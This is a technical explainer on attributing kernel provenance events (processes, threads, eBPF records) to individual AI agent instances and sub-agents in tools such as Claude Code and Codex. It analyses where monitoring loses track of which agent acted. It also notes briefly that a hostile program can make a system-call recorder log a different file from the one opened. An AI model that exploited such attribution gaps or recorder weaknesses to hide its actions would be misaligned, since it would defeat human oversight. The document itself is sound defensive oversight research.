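# Matching operating-system processes to AI agent instances in provenance records

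## What does the kernel record, and what is an agent instance?

Operating-system provenance is a record of what each process, or running program, on a computer read, wrote, started or contacted. Security staff use it to detect intrusions and trace them back to their entry point. An AI agent is a program loop in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary code carries it out. When an agent overwrites a file or leaks a password, investigators need to know which agent did it, but the operating system's records identify only the process. Several agents may have shared that process, or one agent may have used a dozen processes. A wrong match can blame one agent for what another did. Wong and Chen (2026), who describe a system called *ExecWeave* for joining the two kinds of record, consider this potentially worse than an acknowledged gap in the record.

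### Processes, threads and system calls

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a number called the process identifier, or PID. A process can contain several threads, which are separate lines of execution that the kernel schedules individually. According to Linux man-pages' *pthreads(7)*, the threads of a process share its global memory, PID and open files, but each thread has its own stack. Each thread also has its own thread ID, which equals the PID if the process has only one thread, according to Linux man-pages' *gettid(2)*.

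The term "PID" can confuse anyone who reads raw records, because users and the kernel use it differently. The threads of a process form a thread group, and what users call the PID is the kernel's thread group ID (TGID). The kernel's "pid" variable holds the ID of an individual thread.

When a process calls `clone`, or the older `fork`, the kernel creates a child process. According to the `clone` manual page that Arch Linux distributes, the child by default gets a separate copy of the caller's memory, and the caller becomes its parent. With the flag `CLONE_THREAD`, the kernel instead creates a new thread in the caller's thread group. A child process often goes on to call `execve`, which replaces the program it is running with a different one. For example, a Python process has a shell as its child after the child calls `execve` to run the shell.

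A process affects the outside world mostly through files and sockets. A socket is one end of a connection to another process, on the same machine or a remote one. To use either, a program must ask the kernel through system calls such as `openat` (open a file), `read`, `write` and `connect`, so a recorder placed at the system calls captures these requests whatever language the program is written in. Work that a process does only in its own memory needs no system call and may leave no trace. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heap overflow, an attack that corrupts a program's memory. Kernel records may not show the overflow itself, but they usually show what the attacker does next.

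### From events to a graph

A provenance graph turns these events into nodes and edges. The nodes are processes, files and sockets; the edges are recorded events. Suppose someone downloads a web page from a command line and then searches it:

1. Shell 900 starts process 901, which runs the download program `curl`.
2. Process 901 receives data from a socket connected to 198.51.100.7.
3. Process 901 writes `page.html`.
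4. Shell 900 starts process 902, which runs the search program `grep`.
5. Process 902 reads `page.html`.

The graph has five nodes and five edges, and each edge points in the direction that data or control moved. An analyst who starts at process 902 and follows the edges backwards reaches `page.html`, then process 901, then the socket. This shows the analyst that the search worked on data from 198.51.100.7, even though 902 never opened a network connection. The path would not count if 902 had read the file before 901 wrote it.

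The walk also assumes that whatever a process writes may depend on everything it read earlier. For `curl`, which has one input and runs for a second, this assumption is harmless. For a process that runs for days, it produces so many false links that researchers call the problem dependency explosion.

On current Linux systems the events often come from eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. *eBPF Documentation* explains that a program attaches to a hook, such as the entry to a system call. Before the kernel accepts the program, a verifier checks that it will always finish and cannot read memory out of bounds. By default, only a privileged process may load one. The program stores the data it collects in structures called maps, which ordinary software can read. It calls a helper function to identify what triggered an event. eBPF Docs'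 *Helper function bpf_get_current_pid_tgid* specifies a 64-bit return value with the thread group ID in the upper 32 bits and the thread ID in the lower 32, so the value cannot identify anything smaller than a thread.

Houssel and colleagues had their test programs record slightly more: both of those numbers, the user ID, the name of the executable and the ID of the control group, a kernel grouping of processes that container software relies on. On a 24-core machine, the type of eBPF program with the lowest overhead, attached at the entry to system calls, added 0.76% of CPU time to a workload of 50,000 web connections and 8.12% to one that wrote 50,000 files. The record is good evidence but not perfect. Of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, 282 take at least one pointer into memory that the calling program can still change, so a hostile program can make the recorder log one file name while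 the kernel opens another. Hooks deeper in the kernel, at the point where it checks permissions, are much less vulnerable to this because the kernel has by then made its own copy of the arguments.

### The agent loop and the agent instance

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how an agent works through the example of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. Codex assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's message, and sends it over the network to the model provider. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, and the request includes an identifier, the `call_id`. Codex runs the command, appends the request and the command's output to the prompt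 under the same `call_id`, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a final message instead of another tool call. One turn of conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Codex sends the accumulated conversation with every request. The provider's interface has an option to refer back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use it, mainly to keep every request stateless. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items and sends that list with later requests. So what distinguishes one conversation from another is stored on the client, in the program that runs the loop.

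The tools run in several places. The shell tool starts a new local process. Web search runs at the provider, so the local kernel can record it only as encrypted traffic. The agent reaches other tools through separate servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

An agent instance is one running agent with its own instructions, context and history. A sub-agent is an agent instance that another instance started to do part of its work. This definition of an instance is close to the one Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, where an instance corresponds to an interaction history, a set of tools and a memory. They compare it with a process ID, which stands for one running instance of a program. But they add in a footnote that an instance is an abstraction and need not match any separation in hardware, since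 a provider can batch the model calls of different instances on the same chip. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines the instance in much the same way and adds that a copied or forked agent is a new instance with its own ID.

An agent instance is easy to confuse with four related things. The model is a trained artifact that thousands of instances can call at once. The provider's server computes the model's responses on a machine whose kernel the user cannot inspect. The host program runs the agent loop, and it may run several loops in parallel. A user's session may begin with one instance and end with ten if the first one delegates.

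Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make similar distinctions for issuing credentials. They separate the model, the agent (a configuration of system prompt, persona and tool grants), the workload (a running process or container), and the authority that a person delegates. The agent instance falls between their configured agent and their workload. They observe that one configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. Process records have trouble with the opposite case, where several instances run inside a single workload, and a credential issued to the workload does not distinguish them.

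How to count agents is contested, and the definition used here is a working one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of the model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which could give either answer. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, is closer to the definition used here. It argues that the entity a user talks to is best understood as bound to a thread of conversation, rather than as the abstract model or a piece of hardware. By contrast, *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes an agent that stays the same when its model, process or machine changes.

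The instance is a better unit than the longer-lived agent for reading process records. Readers can combine a chain of instances into a longer-lived agent, but if a log names only that agent, they cannot tell which instance opened a file.

### Two agents on one thread

Agents spend most of their time waiting, for the model or for a tool. A host program can therefore run many of them on one thread, as coroutines. A coroutine is a function that can pause and later resume where it stopped, and an event loop is the code that decides which paused coroutine runs next. In Python-like pseudocode:

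```python
async def agent(history):
    while True:
        reply = await ask_model(history)           # may pause here
        if reply.tool_call is None:
            return reply.text
        result = await run_tool(reply.tool_call)   # and here
        history += [reply, result]

async def main():
    b = create_task(agent(["Write a patch from notes.txt"]))
    c = create_task(agent(["Run the tests in the sandbox"]))
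    await b
    await c
```

The two calls to `create_task` put both agents on the event loop's list of work. The main function pauses at `await b`, and the loop starts the first agent, which sends its prompt and waits for the response. The loop then starts the second agent, which does the same. From then on, the agent whose response arrives first runs next, until it has to wait again. (`await` alone does not force a pause. *A Conceptual Overview of asyncio*, in the Python documentation, explains that control returns to the loop only when something further down the chain of calls has to wait.) Each agent has its own `history`, so they are two agent instances by the definition above.

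Python documentation's *Developing with asyncio* says that an event loop runs all its tasks in its own thread, one at a time. When agents run as tasks in the same loop, switching between them happens in ordinary code inside the process. The loop does make system calls to check which sockets have data ready, but those calls include socket numbers, not task names. If one agent opens a file and another opens a different file a few milliseconds later, both events reach the kernel with the same PID and thread ID. A programmer can send slow work to other threads or processes, which changes the IDs, but the ID of a worker thread that takes jobs from every agent doesn't show which agent a job came from.

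### The application's own record

The application trace usually contains the names missing from the kernel's events. The agent's own software writes this log of prompts, model calls, delegations and tool calls. Wong and Chen list what such a log can hold, including the arguments and result of each tool call and the identity of the agent that made it. A process number provides none of this. The log misses whatever happens beyond the point where a developer placed the logging code. If a tool launches a second program or opens an undeclared file, the trace may contain nothing about it. Its entries are also reports rather than observations, so a logged shell command does not prove that the command ran.

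Kernel events can show the second program and the undeclared file whether or not the application reported them, but they carry no prompt, `call_id` or agent name. The text of a model's response is encrypted by the time it crosses the socket, so the eBPF tool AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads it inside the process.

### A constructed example

An invented run illustrates the difference. Process 4100 is a Python program with one thread. It hosts three agent instances as coroutines: an orchestrator A and its sub-agents B and C. These agents are co-resident, meaning that they share a process at the same time. A asks B to write a patch and C to run tests in a remote sandbox, a disposable machine elsewhere on the network. Both sub-agents also look things up through a local tool server, process 4200, which was running before 4100 started. (Linux reuses process numbers, so a higher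 number doesn't always mean a later start.) The list omits replies, traffic with the model provider, and routine events such as library loading. Times are in seconds from the start of the run.

| No. | Time | Process | Kernel event | Agent responsible (not in the record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 4100 | begins running `agents.py` | none yet |
| 2 | 1.210 | 4100 | opens and reads `notes.txt` | B |
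| 3 | 1.216 | 4100 | opens and reads `config.env` | C |
| 4 | 1.480 | 4100 | connects to the local port of process 4200 | B |
| 5 | 1.482 | 4100 | sends data to 4200 | B |
| 6 | 1.490 | 4100 | sends data to 4200 on the same connection | C |
| 7 | 1.900 | 4100 | starts child process 4107 | B |
| 8 | 1.903 | 4107 | begins running `/bin/sh` | B |
| 9 | 2.050 | 4100 | connects to 203.0.113.20, port 443 (the sandbox) | C |
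| 10 | 2.120 | 4100 | sends encrypted data (the HTTPS request) | C |
| 11 | 2.300 | 4107 | opens and writes `out.patch` | B |
| 12 | 2.310 | 4107 | exits | B |

The last column can be filled in only because the example is invented. An analyst with only the kernel record would have the other columns, where eight of the eleven events that B and C caused look like either a single actor's work or its communication with a server. The other three belong to process 4107, whose parent is again 4100.

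The application trace of the same run would show A delegating to B and C at 0.950, B calling the shell tool at 1.895, and C calling the sandbox tool at 2.045, each call with its `call_id`. It would not contain the number 4107. Neither record shows what the tests did inside the sandbox, because another machine's kernel handled it. The two local records share no identifier, so anyone joining them must rely on clock times, command text, and the names of files and hosts.

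## Where do agents and processes fail to line up?

In the constructed run, process 4100 hosts three agents, while agent B acts through processes 4100, 4107 and 4200. Both are common in current software. The match between agents and processes can also change when a saved agent continues in a new process or a process starts work for a new agent.

### Several agents in one process

Coroutines leave very little evidence of which agent is running. Even the event loop's system calls don't reliably mark the switches between agents. On Linux the loop usually waits for network data with `epoll_wait`, and a single call can return sockets for two agents, B and C. The loop then runs B until B has to wait, runs C until C has to wait, and only then calls `epoll_wait` again. Files the agents open between the two calls appear in the record as one series of events from one thread.

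Many hosts send slow work, such as reading a large file, to a pool of worker threads. The workers' thread IDs don't separate agents B and C, because jobs wait in a queue in the process's memory and the next free worker takes the next job. Waking a sleeping worker usually takes a `futex` call, but the call contains a memory address and no information about the job. Grouping events by thread can also split one agent's work. When a Python program built on `asyncio` connects to a server by name, it looks up the name on a pool thread and connects from the main thread, so two steps of one action have different thread IDs. Thread IDs separate agents reliably only if the program reserves a thread for each agent and runs all of that agent's work on it.

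Connection pools cause a different error. HTTP libraries keep a connection open after a response and reuse it for the next request to the same server, since setting up a new encrypted connection takes extra round trips. In the constructed run, B opened the connection to process 4200, and C sent a request over it 8 milliseconds after B's. An analyst who credits all traffic to the agent that opened the connection would credit C's request to B. HTTP/2 can carry several requests over one connection at the same time, so a single `write` call may contain parts of both B's and C's requests. Even with a perfect log of which agent ran when, an analyst could not assign such a call to one agent, because both agents caused it.

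Hand-offs between agents may not appear in the kernel's record. When agent A delegates to agent B, the host program can put the instruction in a queue in its own memory and later add it to B's prompt. Neither step needs a system call, so the kernel doesn't record the delegation or any data the agents exchange afterwards.

Some programs pass messages between agents through files instead, which gives investigators more evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a team of agents that write messages to each other's mailbox files, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The file name contains the recipient's name, as in `inboxes/researcher.json`, so a kernel record of the write identifies the recipient. The record doesn't identify the sender if the whole team runs in one process.

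### How current software hosts sub-agents

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) classifies agent systems by their relation to the operating system. The multi-agent frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI represent agents as objects or coroutines that typically share one process. The coding agents OpenHands, SWE-agent and Devin run their shells and browsers in an isolated container, but the loops that query the model run outside it in a controller process. Multiple agents are typically coroutines or threads of that controller. Ke's own system gives every agent a process, and the comparison supports the argument for that design. A developer can also run a separate copy of a LangGraph program for each agent, so the framework's name is not enough to tell how a particular program ran.

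In Claude Code, a display setting can determine whether a team of agents runs in one process or several. Agent teams are experimental and off by default. A team has a lead and several teammates, each with its own context. In the default mode, which Anthropic calls "in-process", all teammates run inside the user's main terminal, and their background work cannot outlive the lead's process. In the other mode, each teammate runs as a separate process in its own pane of a terminal program such as tmux. A team can also form without the user requesting one. While the feature is on, if Claude names a new subagent, Claude Code usually launches it as a teammate without asking the user to confirm.

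Claude Code also has ordinary subagents, which don't need the team feature. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, up to 20 can run at once in a session by default, nested up to three layers deep. It is unclear whether each has its own process, because two unofficial guides disagree. *Chapter 12*, part of a comparison of Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, describes separate child processes that return their results through standard output. *Subagents* describes them as running inside the parent's process, with a JavaScript facility called AsyncLocalStorage keeping their contexts separate. Both guides describe nesting as unlimited, which conflicts with Anthropic's current limit, so neither is reliable for the current version. Anyone with access to the machine can test the installed version by starting a subagent and checking whether another Claude Code process appears.

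OpenAI's *Subagents* calls Codex sub-agents "agent threads" and gives a default limit of six open at once. These threads are conversations, not kernel threads. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, explains that a long-lived process called the App Server hosts them, with one session of the core agent code for each conversation. *Chapter 12* adds that each child agent runs as an asynchronous task in its parent's process. Codex also has an experimental tool that starts one sub-agent for every row of a spreadsheet file. A file with 300 rows would produce 300 agent instances, and if they all run as tasks in the parent's process, the kernel may record no process start for any of them.

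OpenAI also has a beta feature that runs sub-agents on its own servers. An application sends a single request, and the model can then create a tree of agents, with names such as `/root/reviewer/tester`. OpenAI creates the agents and passes messages between them, so the user's machine starts no process for any of them. Any agent in the tree may call tools that the developer has defined, which still run in the developer's application. Over ordinary HTTP, the response ends once every active agent has either finished or paused for such a tool. The application then runs all the outstanding calls and returns the results in a new request.

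One local process may open files for several remote agents in quick succession. Each call arrives with the name of the agent that made it. But in OpenAI's sample code, the function that executes the call, and so would open the file, receives only the tool's name and arguments. The agent's name stays in the conversation history.

Wong and Chen tested *ExecWeave* on a real group chat in AutoGen. The chat used a small language model served on the same machine by the program Ollama. A collector outside AutoGen took snapshots of processes and network connections every 20 milliseconds, while an adapter for AutoGen recorded what the agents did. The chat made four model requests and received four responses. *ExecWeave* joined the two records into a graph of 60 nodes and 61 edges. Three edges connected agents to processes, all to the single process that ran AutoGen.

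Wong and Chen count this as a success because the test was meant to check whether their software could connect the two kinds of record. The result also shows why it is difficult to attribute an action to an agent. If that process had changed a file, an investigator who followed the graph from the file to the process and then to the agents would find three agents, with no reason to prefer one. The test was a single run of one AutoGen version, so it does not show how often this happens. The agents' names came from the adapter, and Wong and Chen note that observing a framework's process from outside does not recover the agents inside it.

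Zheng and colleagues monitored a larger group, six Claude Code subagents working on one code repository. AgentSight retained 3,153 events after correlating its records, and the team could see that the front-end and testing agents sometimes delayed each other by competing for file locks. They did not report how many events they had assigned to the right agent.

### The cost in false links

In the constructed run, B reads `notes.txt`, C reads `config.env`, and B's shell later writes `out.patch`. Process 4100 had read both files by the time it started the shell, so a backward search from `out.patch` reaches both. If `config.env` contains a password, a reader could infer from the graph that the password may be in the patch, even though B never opened `config.env`.

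Dependency explosion, the growth of such false links in a long-running process, gets worse when agents share the process. Suppose four agents each make 10 reads and then 5 writes. Assume that all 40 reads come before all 20 writes, and that the agents pass no information to each other. The number of links from a read to a write is:

- with process-level tracking, 40 × 20 = 800;
- with agent-level tracking, 4 × (10 × 5) = 200.

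The other 600 links connect one agent's read to another agent's write, so 75% of the process-level links are false. For n agents that each make r reads and w writes, process-level tracking gives nr × nw = n²rw links and agent-level tracking gives nrw. The false share is 1 − nrw/(n²rw) = 1 − 1/n, which depends only on the number of agents. It is 50% for two agents sharing a process, 83% for six and 95% for twenty.

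These shares are maximums, because a write cannot depend on a read that comes after it. Suppose the four agents take turns, and each finishes its reads, then its writes, before the next begins. The first agent's 5 writes follow 10 reads, the second agent's follow 20, and so on, for a total of 5 × (10 + 20 + 30 + 40) = 500 links. The same 200 are true, so 300, or 60%, are false. For n agents, the false share is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

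No other order of events gives a smaller share of false links, as long as each agent does all its reading before its writing. For any read and write by agent X and any read and write by agent Y, process-level tracking creates at least one false link. If X's read comes before Y's write, the false link is between those two events. Otherwise, Y's write comes before X's read, so Y's read must come before X's write, and the false link is between that read and write. So with four equal agents, the false share is between 60% and 75% however their work is interleaved.

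The assumption that the agents share no information matters more. If B reports the contents of `notes.txt` to C through an in-memory queue, C's later writes may depend on that file, and agent-level tracking would miss the dependency unless it also recorded the hand-off. If all four agents share everything they read before any of them writes, all 800 links are real and agent-level tracking misses 600 of them. Real teams fall somewhere in between. An orchestrator that collects its sub-agents' reports may depend on much of what they read, while two sub-agents that never communicate depend only on their own reads and on what the orchestrator sent them. Splitting a process by agent is therefore an improvement only if the provenance record also includes the information agents pass to each other.

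Within a single agent, it is more reasonable to assume that a write may depend on every earlier read. The model receives the accumulated conversation with every request, so anything the agent has read can influence its next action, at least until the program shortens the history. Some of the 200 agent-level links may still be false, because an agent can read a file and not use it.

### One agent in several processes

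A shell command starts at least one new process, and a pipeline such as `grep error log.txt | sort` starts one for each program. A coding agent that runs hundreds of commands therefore adds hundreds of processes to the record, most of them short-lived. Their parent links can be used to trace them back to the host process, but only if the recorder catches them. Wong and Chen tested *ExecWeave*'s portable collector, which takes periodic snapshots, on child processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. It detected 18 out of 30 with a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and none with a snapshot every half second. A recorder attached to the kernel's process-creation events does not miss processes by falling between snapshots.

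Other commands keep running after the agent that started them has finished its work. Anthropic explains that a background subagent in Claude Code can finish its turn and leave a shell command running. If the command writes a file ten minutes later, the write is still a result of that subagent's work, even though the subagent is idle and another may be active. An investigator who attributes each write to the agent that was active at the time would misattribute this one.

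Containers can make processes harder to match to agents. Each container has its own view of files, network connections and process numbers. Linux containers normally use the host machine's kernel, so a recorder on the host can observe them, but process 1 inside a container has a different number outside it. Parent links can also fail to lead back to the agent. With Docker, a common container system, the `docker` command sends a request to a background service, which creates the container, so the container's first process descends from that service rather than from the agent's host process.

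Systems differ in what they run inside a container. OpenHands runs only the tools in the container and keeps its agent loop outside. For the web version of Codex, Chen describes a worker that prepares a container with the user's code and launches the App Server inside it, so the agent loop runs there too. A container ID could therefore identify either one agent's tools or a host program with all of its agents.

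Shared tool servers combine both kinds of mismatch. In the constructed run, B and C both send requests to process 4200. If 4200 reads a file to answer one of them, the kernel attributes the read to 4200. Process 4200 started before 4100 and is not its child, so the process tree contains no path from the read to either agent. The only connection is the socket, which both agents used. The server also has its own dependency explosion, because process-level tracking ties each reply to everything the server has read for any client.

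When the work takes place on another machine, the socket may be all that the local record contains. Here is C's call to the remote sandbox again, with invented byte counts and the reply that the earlier list omitted:

```text
time    process  thread  event    details
2.050   4100     4100    connect  203.0.113.20, port 443
2.120   4100     4100    send     1,843 bytes
9.870   4100     4100    receive  5,210 bytes
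```

An investigator can conclude from this that process 4100 contacted that address, sent 1,843 bytes and got 5,210 bytes back 7.75 seconds later, but not that any tests ran. The delay could be the running time of the tests or time spent in a queue, and the address may belong to a gateway that forwards requests to hundreds of machines. The sandbox's kernel may have recorded what the tests did under its own process numbers, but an investigator can join the two records only if the request carried an identifier.

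Wong and Chen set the same limit on local evidence. For a remote MCP server, local records can establish that the client made a call and reached the network, but not what the tool then did. They also warn against inferring too much from a file access followed by a connection, because a process that opens `config.env` and then contacts a server has not necessarily sent the file.

Tools hosted by the model provider leave even less evidence. In the local record, a web search run by the provider looks like an ordinary model response, perhaps a slower or larger one. With OpenAI's hosted sub-agents, one persistent connection can carry the requests and results of the entire tree of agents, and the messages between agents are encrypted even in the items the application receives. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sessions can also exchange messages with sessions on other machines or in the cloud,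 so one task may continue on a computer whose kernel records the investigator cannot obtain.

### When the match changes over time

An agent can outlive its process. Claude Code saves each subagent's conversation in a file whose name contains the agent's ID. According to Anthropic, if the user quits the program and later resumes the session, Claude can continue the subagent with its full history and under the same ID. The resumed subagent is the same agent instance by the definition used here, because it has the same instructions, context and history, but the kernel records one process ending and an unrelated one starting, perhaps days later.

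The old process wrote the saved conversation to a file and the new one read it, so a provenance graph contains a path from one to the other. This path is good evidence that the conversation history reached the new process, but weaker evidence that the agent ran again, because a backup program or a text search would read the same file. Some agents also do not survive a restart. Claude Code does not restore in-process teammates when a user resumes a session, and Anthropic warns that the lead agent may try to message teammates that no longer exist.

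Saved conversations also make it possible to copy an agent. Chen lists forking among the operations that Codex supports on its conversation threads. This kind of forking copies a conversation and is unrelated to the kernel's `fork` call. Both copies may continue in the same process. The new copy is a separate agent instance, but it starts with everything the original had read, so its first write may depend on a file that the original opened an hour before the copy existed. Agent-level tracking has to carry those earlier reads over to the copy, or it will miss dependencies.

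Ke's system shows the reverse case, in which the process ID (PID) stays the same but the context is lost. Each agent is a process, and an agent whose context is nearly full can replace its program with a fresh copy through `exec`. This erases the conversation in memory, but the agent keeps its assigned task by default and can pass notes to its next stage through environment variables or files. In one test with 178,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word), an agent did this nine times. An analyst could reasonably count one agent if agents are defined by task, or ten if they are defined by context and history. The kernel records each `execve` call, so the analyst can find the points where the context restarted under either definition.

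A process can also keep running after its agents have finished. Servers often maintain a set of worker processes and give each new job to whichever worker is free. Wong and Chen note that a process reused for several actions need not produce a new start event for each one. When a worker switches from one agent to another, the kernel may therefore record only further reads and writes under the same PID. The Codex App Server, which is built to run for a long time, raises the same problem if it hosts one conversation after another.

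Agents take turns in this case, so the earlier formula applies. If a worker serves 100 agents in succession, each with the same number of reads followed by the same number of writes, then 99/101, or about 98%, of the process-level links are false. This assumes the worker keeps nothing from one agent to the next. Discarding a conversation from memory needs no system call, so the kernel's record cannot be used to confirm that it happened. A cached file or a leftover environment variable would make some of the links real.

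To attribute an event correctly, an investigator needs the hosting relation: the record of which agent instance was running in which process during which interval. Suppose process 4100 exits after a minute. Process 5310 starts later, resumes B from its saved conversation, and then takes on a new agent, D. The hosting relation might be as follows, in seconds from the start of the run:

| Agent instance | Process | From | To |
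|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4100 | 0.9 | 60 |
| B | 4100 | 0.95 | 60 |
| C | 4100 | 0.95 | 60 |
| B | 5310 | 300 | 340 |
| D | 5310 | 345 | 400 |

In process 5310, an event at 320 seconds belongs to B, and one at 350 seconds belongs to D. In process 4100, an event at 1.216 seconds could belong to A, B or C, because their intervals in the table overlap. Process 4107 is missing from the table because it never hosted an agent. It ran a shell command for B but held none of B's instructions or history. The kernel can supply the process numbers and the times at which 4100 and 5310 started and exited, but the agents' names and the switch from B to D inside 5310 must come from another source.

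## Which facts about an agent's lineage survive in process records?

An investigator often has only the kernel's record of what each process did, without the hosting relation. From that record, the investigator can establish some facts about the agents and narrow others to a short list of possibilities, but cannot determine the rest. A test based on the definitions above can distinguish these three kinds of fact.

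### The survival test

An agent-level history is a complete account of a run, including any work on other machines. It records which agent instances existed, which process hosted each one and when, who delegated to whom, what each agent did, and what the agents told each other. A recorder stores only the events it captures, with their process numbers and times, and drops everything else, including the agents' names.

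Two different histories can leave the same record. For a record r, let H(r) be the set of histories that could have left it. A fact survives in r if it is true in every history in H(r). If it is true in some of these histories and false in others, no analysis of r alone can determine whether it is true, because r would look the same either way.

A fact does not survive if two histories that differ on it would leave the same record. In the constructed run, B wrote the patch and C used the sandbox. Swapping the two names throughout gives a history in which C wrote the patch and B used the sandbox. Every event keeps its process number, time and file name, so the kernel record is identical. "B started the shell" therefore does not survive. "Process 4107 is a child of 4100" does survive, because no history without that event could have left this record.

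Information the investigator has from other sources removes histories from H(r), so more facts may survive. For example, a list of the agents in process 4100 removes every history in which some other agent ran there. If the recorder loses events, H(r) also includes histories with events that never reached the log, so fewer facts may survive.

Database researchers apply the same idea to tables with missing entries. Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Incomplete Data*, define certain answers as those that are true in every possible world the incomplete database represents. In their example, a bookshop has three orders and two payments, and one payment is missing its order number. The other payment matches one order, so at least one of the remaining two must be unpaid, but the database doesn't show which. *Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (2019) uses the weaker term "possible"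 for an entry that appears in at least one world. In the constructed run, "B started the shell" is possible, and "A, B or C started the shell" is certain.

In the bookshop example, a query for customers who paid either for order 2 or for some other order should return both customers, whatever the missing number is. SQL, the standard database language, returns only the customer whose entry is complete. A provenance search tool that requires one agent name per event could likewise leave out an event that A, B or C must have caused.

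Whether a fact about an agent's lineage survives depends on the particular record. In *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views*, Francis, Segoufin and Sirangelo (2015) study a stricter property for graph databases, which requires a partial view to contain enough to answer a question whatever the full database holds. "Which agent caused this write?" fails this test because swapping the agents' names gives two histories with the same record but different answers. An investigator can still answer the question with certainty for a particular run if, for example, they know that only one agent was running.

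### The constructed run, fact by fact

The table below applies the test to the constructed run. It assumes that the recorder lost nothing on the local machine, that the investigator knows A, B and C were the only agents in process 4100, and that the host program never starts a shell for its own purposes. Without the list of agents, the facts in the middle class could be traced only to something in process 4100.

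| Class | Fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Process 4107 descends from 4100 | The record contains the process start |
| Survives | 4107 wrote `out.patch` | The record contains the write and its result |
| Survives | 4107 ran as a given user | The recorder stored the user ID |
| Survives only as a choice | A, B or C started the shell | Exchanging the agents' names leaves the record unchanged |
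| Survives only as a choice | A, B or C opened `config.env` | Same reason |
| Lost | A delegated to B | The host program could have started B directly, with the same kernel events |
| Lost | Which agent's context held `config.env` | The program can copy text between contexts without a system call |
| Lost | What the remote sandbox did | Another machine's kernel handled it |

The second row depends on how the recorder works. Houssel and colleagues point out that a recorder that logs system calls on entry may log an operation that the kernel then refuses. If the log doesn't include the result, H(r) includes a history in which the write failed, so the record shows only that the process attempted the write.

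Opening `config.env` and having it in context are in different classes because knowing who opened the file doesn't establish whose context it entered. One of three agents opened the file, but once the text was in the process's memory, the program could have put it in the prompts of any combination of the three, including none. The record rules out none of these 2³ = 8 possibilities. It shows only that process 4100 did not read the file before 1.216 seconds.

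Process records can link two events to the same agent even when they don't identify that agent. Process 4107 hosted no agent, so whichever agent started the shell is also responsible for `out.patch`. An investigator can attribute both events to one agent without knowing which. An investigator can't assume that the agent that opened the sandbox connection also sent the data over it, because agents can share connections.

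Process-level records share this problem with other summaries that group several actors into one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2009) studied scientific workflows in which a single box stands for a group of tasks, in *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*. They found that a careless grouping may not preserve the data flow between tasks and can mislead anyone who analyses provenance with it. Process 4100 is such a grouping, which is why there is a false link from `config.env` to `out.patch`.

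### Candidate sets and missing information

The candidate set of an event is the set of agent instances that could have caused it, given what has been recorded. An investigator with a hosting relation can find it as follows:

1. If the process that caused the event was hosting agents at the time, take those agents.
2. If it was not, follow its parent links up to the nearest process that did host agents. Take the agents that were there when that process started the child on this path. The time of the event itself doesn't matter.
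3. If no ancestor hosted an agent, as with the tool server 4200, apply steps 1 and 2 to every process that had contacted it before the event.
4. Add the host program or the server itself if its own code could have caused the event.

For the write to `out.patch`, step 2 leads from 4107 to 4100 at 1.900 seconds and gives {A, B, C}.

The number of agents that could be responsible for an event gives a measure of the missing information. If k agents are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ k bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. That is 1 bit per event for two agents, about 1.6 for three, and about 2.6 for six. If one of the six has a 50% chance of being responsible and the others 10% each, the figure falls to about 2.2 bits, but choosing the most likely agent would still be wrong half the time.

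When several events must belong to the same agent, identifying that agent once is enough to attribute them all. In the constructed run, B and C caused eleven events, eight of them in process 4100. Each of the eight has three candidate agents, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to assign them, or about 12.7 bits. The three events in process 4107 don't increase this number, because they belong to whichever agent started the shell. Without the parent link, all eleven events would need to be attributed separately, giving 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible assignments, or about 17.4 bits.

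If a process hosts only one agent, no bits are needed to identify that agent, provided that the process's own code and other clients can be ruled out. A hosting relation can also identify agents without any bits if they take turns, as B and D did in process 5310, but not if they overlap, as A, B and C did in process 4100.

An event in process 5310 at 342 seconds, between B's interval and D's, would have no candidate agents. Events like this are worth investigating because either the host program acted on its own or the hosting relation is wrong.

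A set with one member can also be wrong. Wong and Chen found this problem when matching in the other direction, from a logged command to the process that ran it. *ExecWeave* makes a match only if exactly one observed process fits. When they removed the true process from the test data and left one other process that fitted the command, the software could match the command to the wrong process. They call this false uniqueness. The same error can occur with agents when the list of agents is incomplete. If process 4100 also hosted an unlisted agent, a set narrowed to B alone might have excluded the responsible agent from the start.

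### Do process-level graphs ever miss a link?

Researchers often describe process-level provenance as imprecise but safe, meaning that it adds false links without missing true ones. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) says in its introduction that with coarse-grained tracking, the analysis "won't miss any of the effects of an attack". If this were always true, the absence of a path between an agent's process and a file would prove that the agent had not affected the file.

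The claim holds within a single process because process-level tracking links each write to every earlier read, regardless of which agent was involved. Between processes, it depends on the recorder capturing every data transfer, and the recorder can miss transfers in several ways.

Remote work is the simplest case in which local process records lose part of the lineage. Suppose C sends the contents of `config.env` to the sandbox, the sandbox copies them to a second server, and another local process downloads them from there. The local graph shows the contents leaving through one socket and the download arriving through another, but it doesn't show the link between them, because the copying happened on machines whose kernels the investigator can't read.

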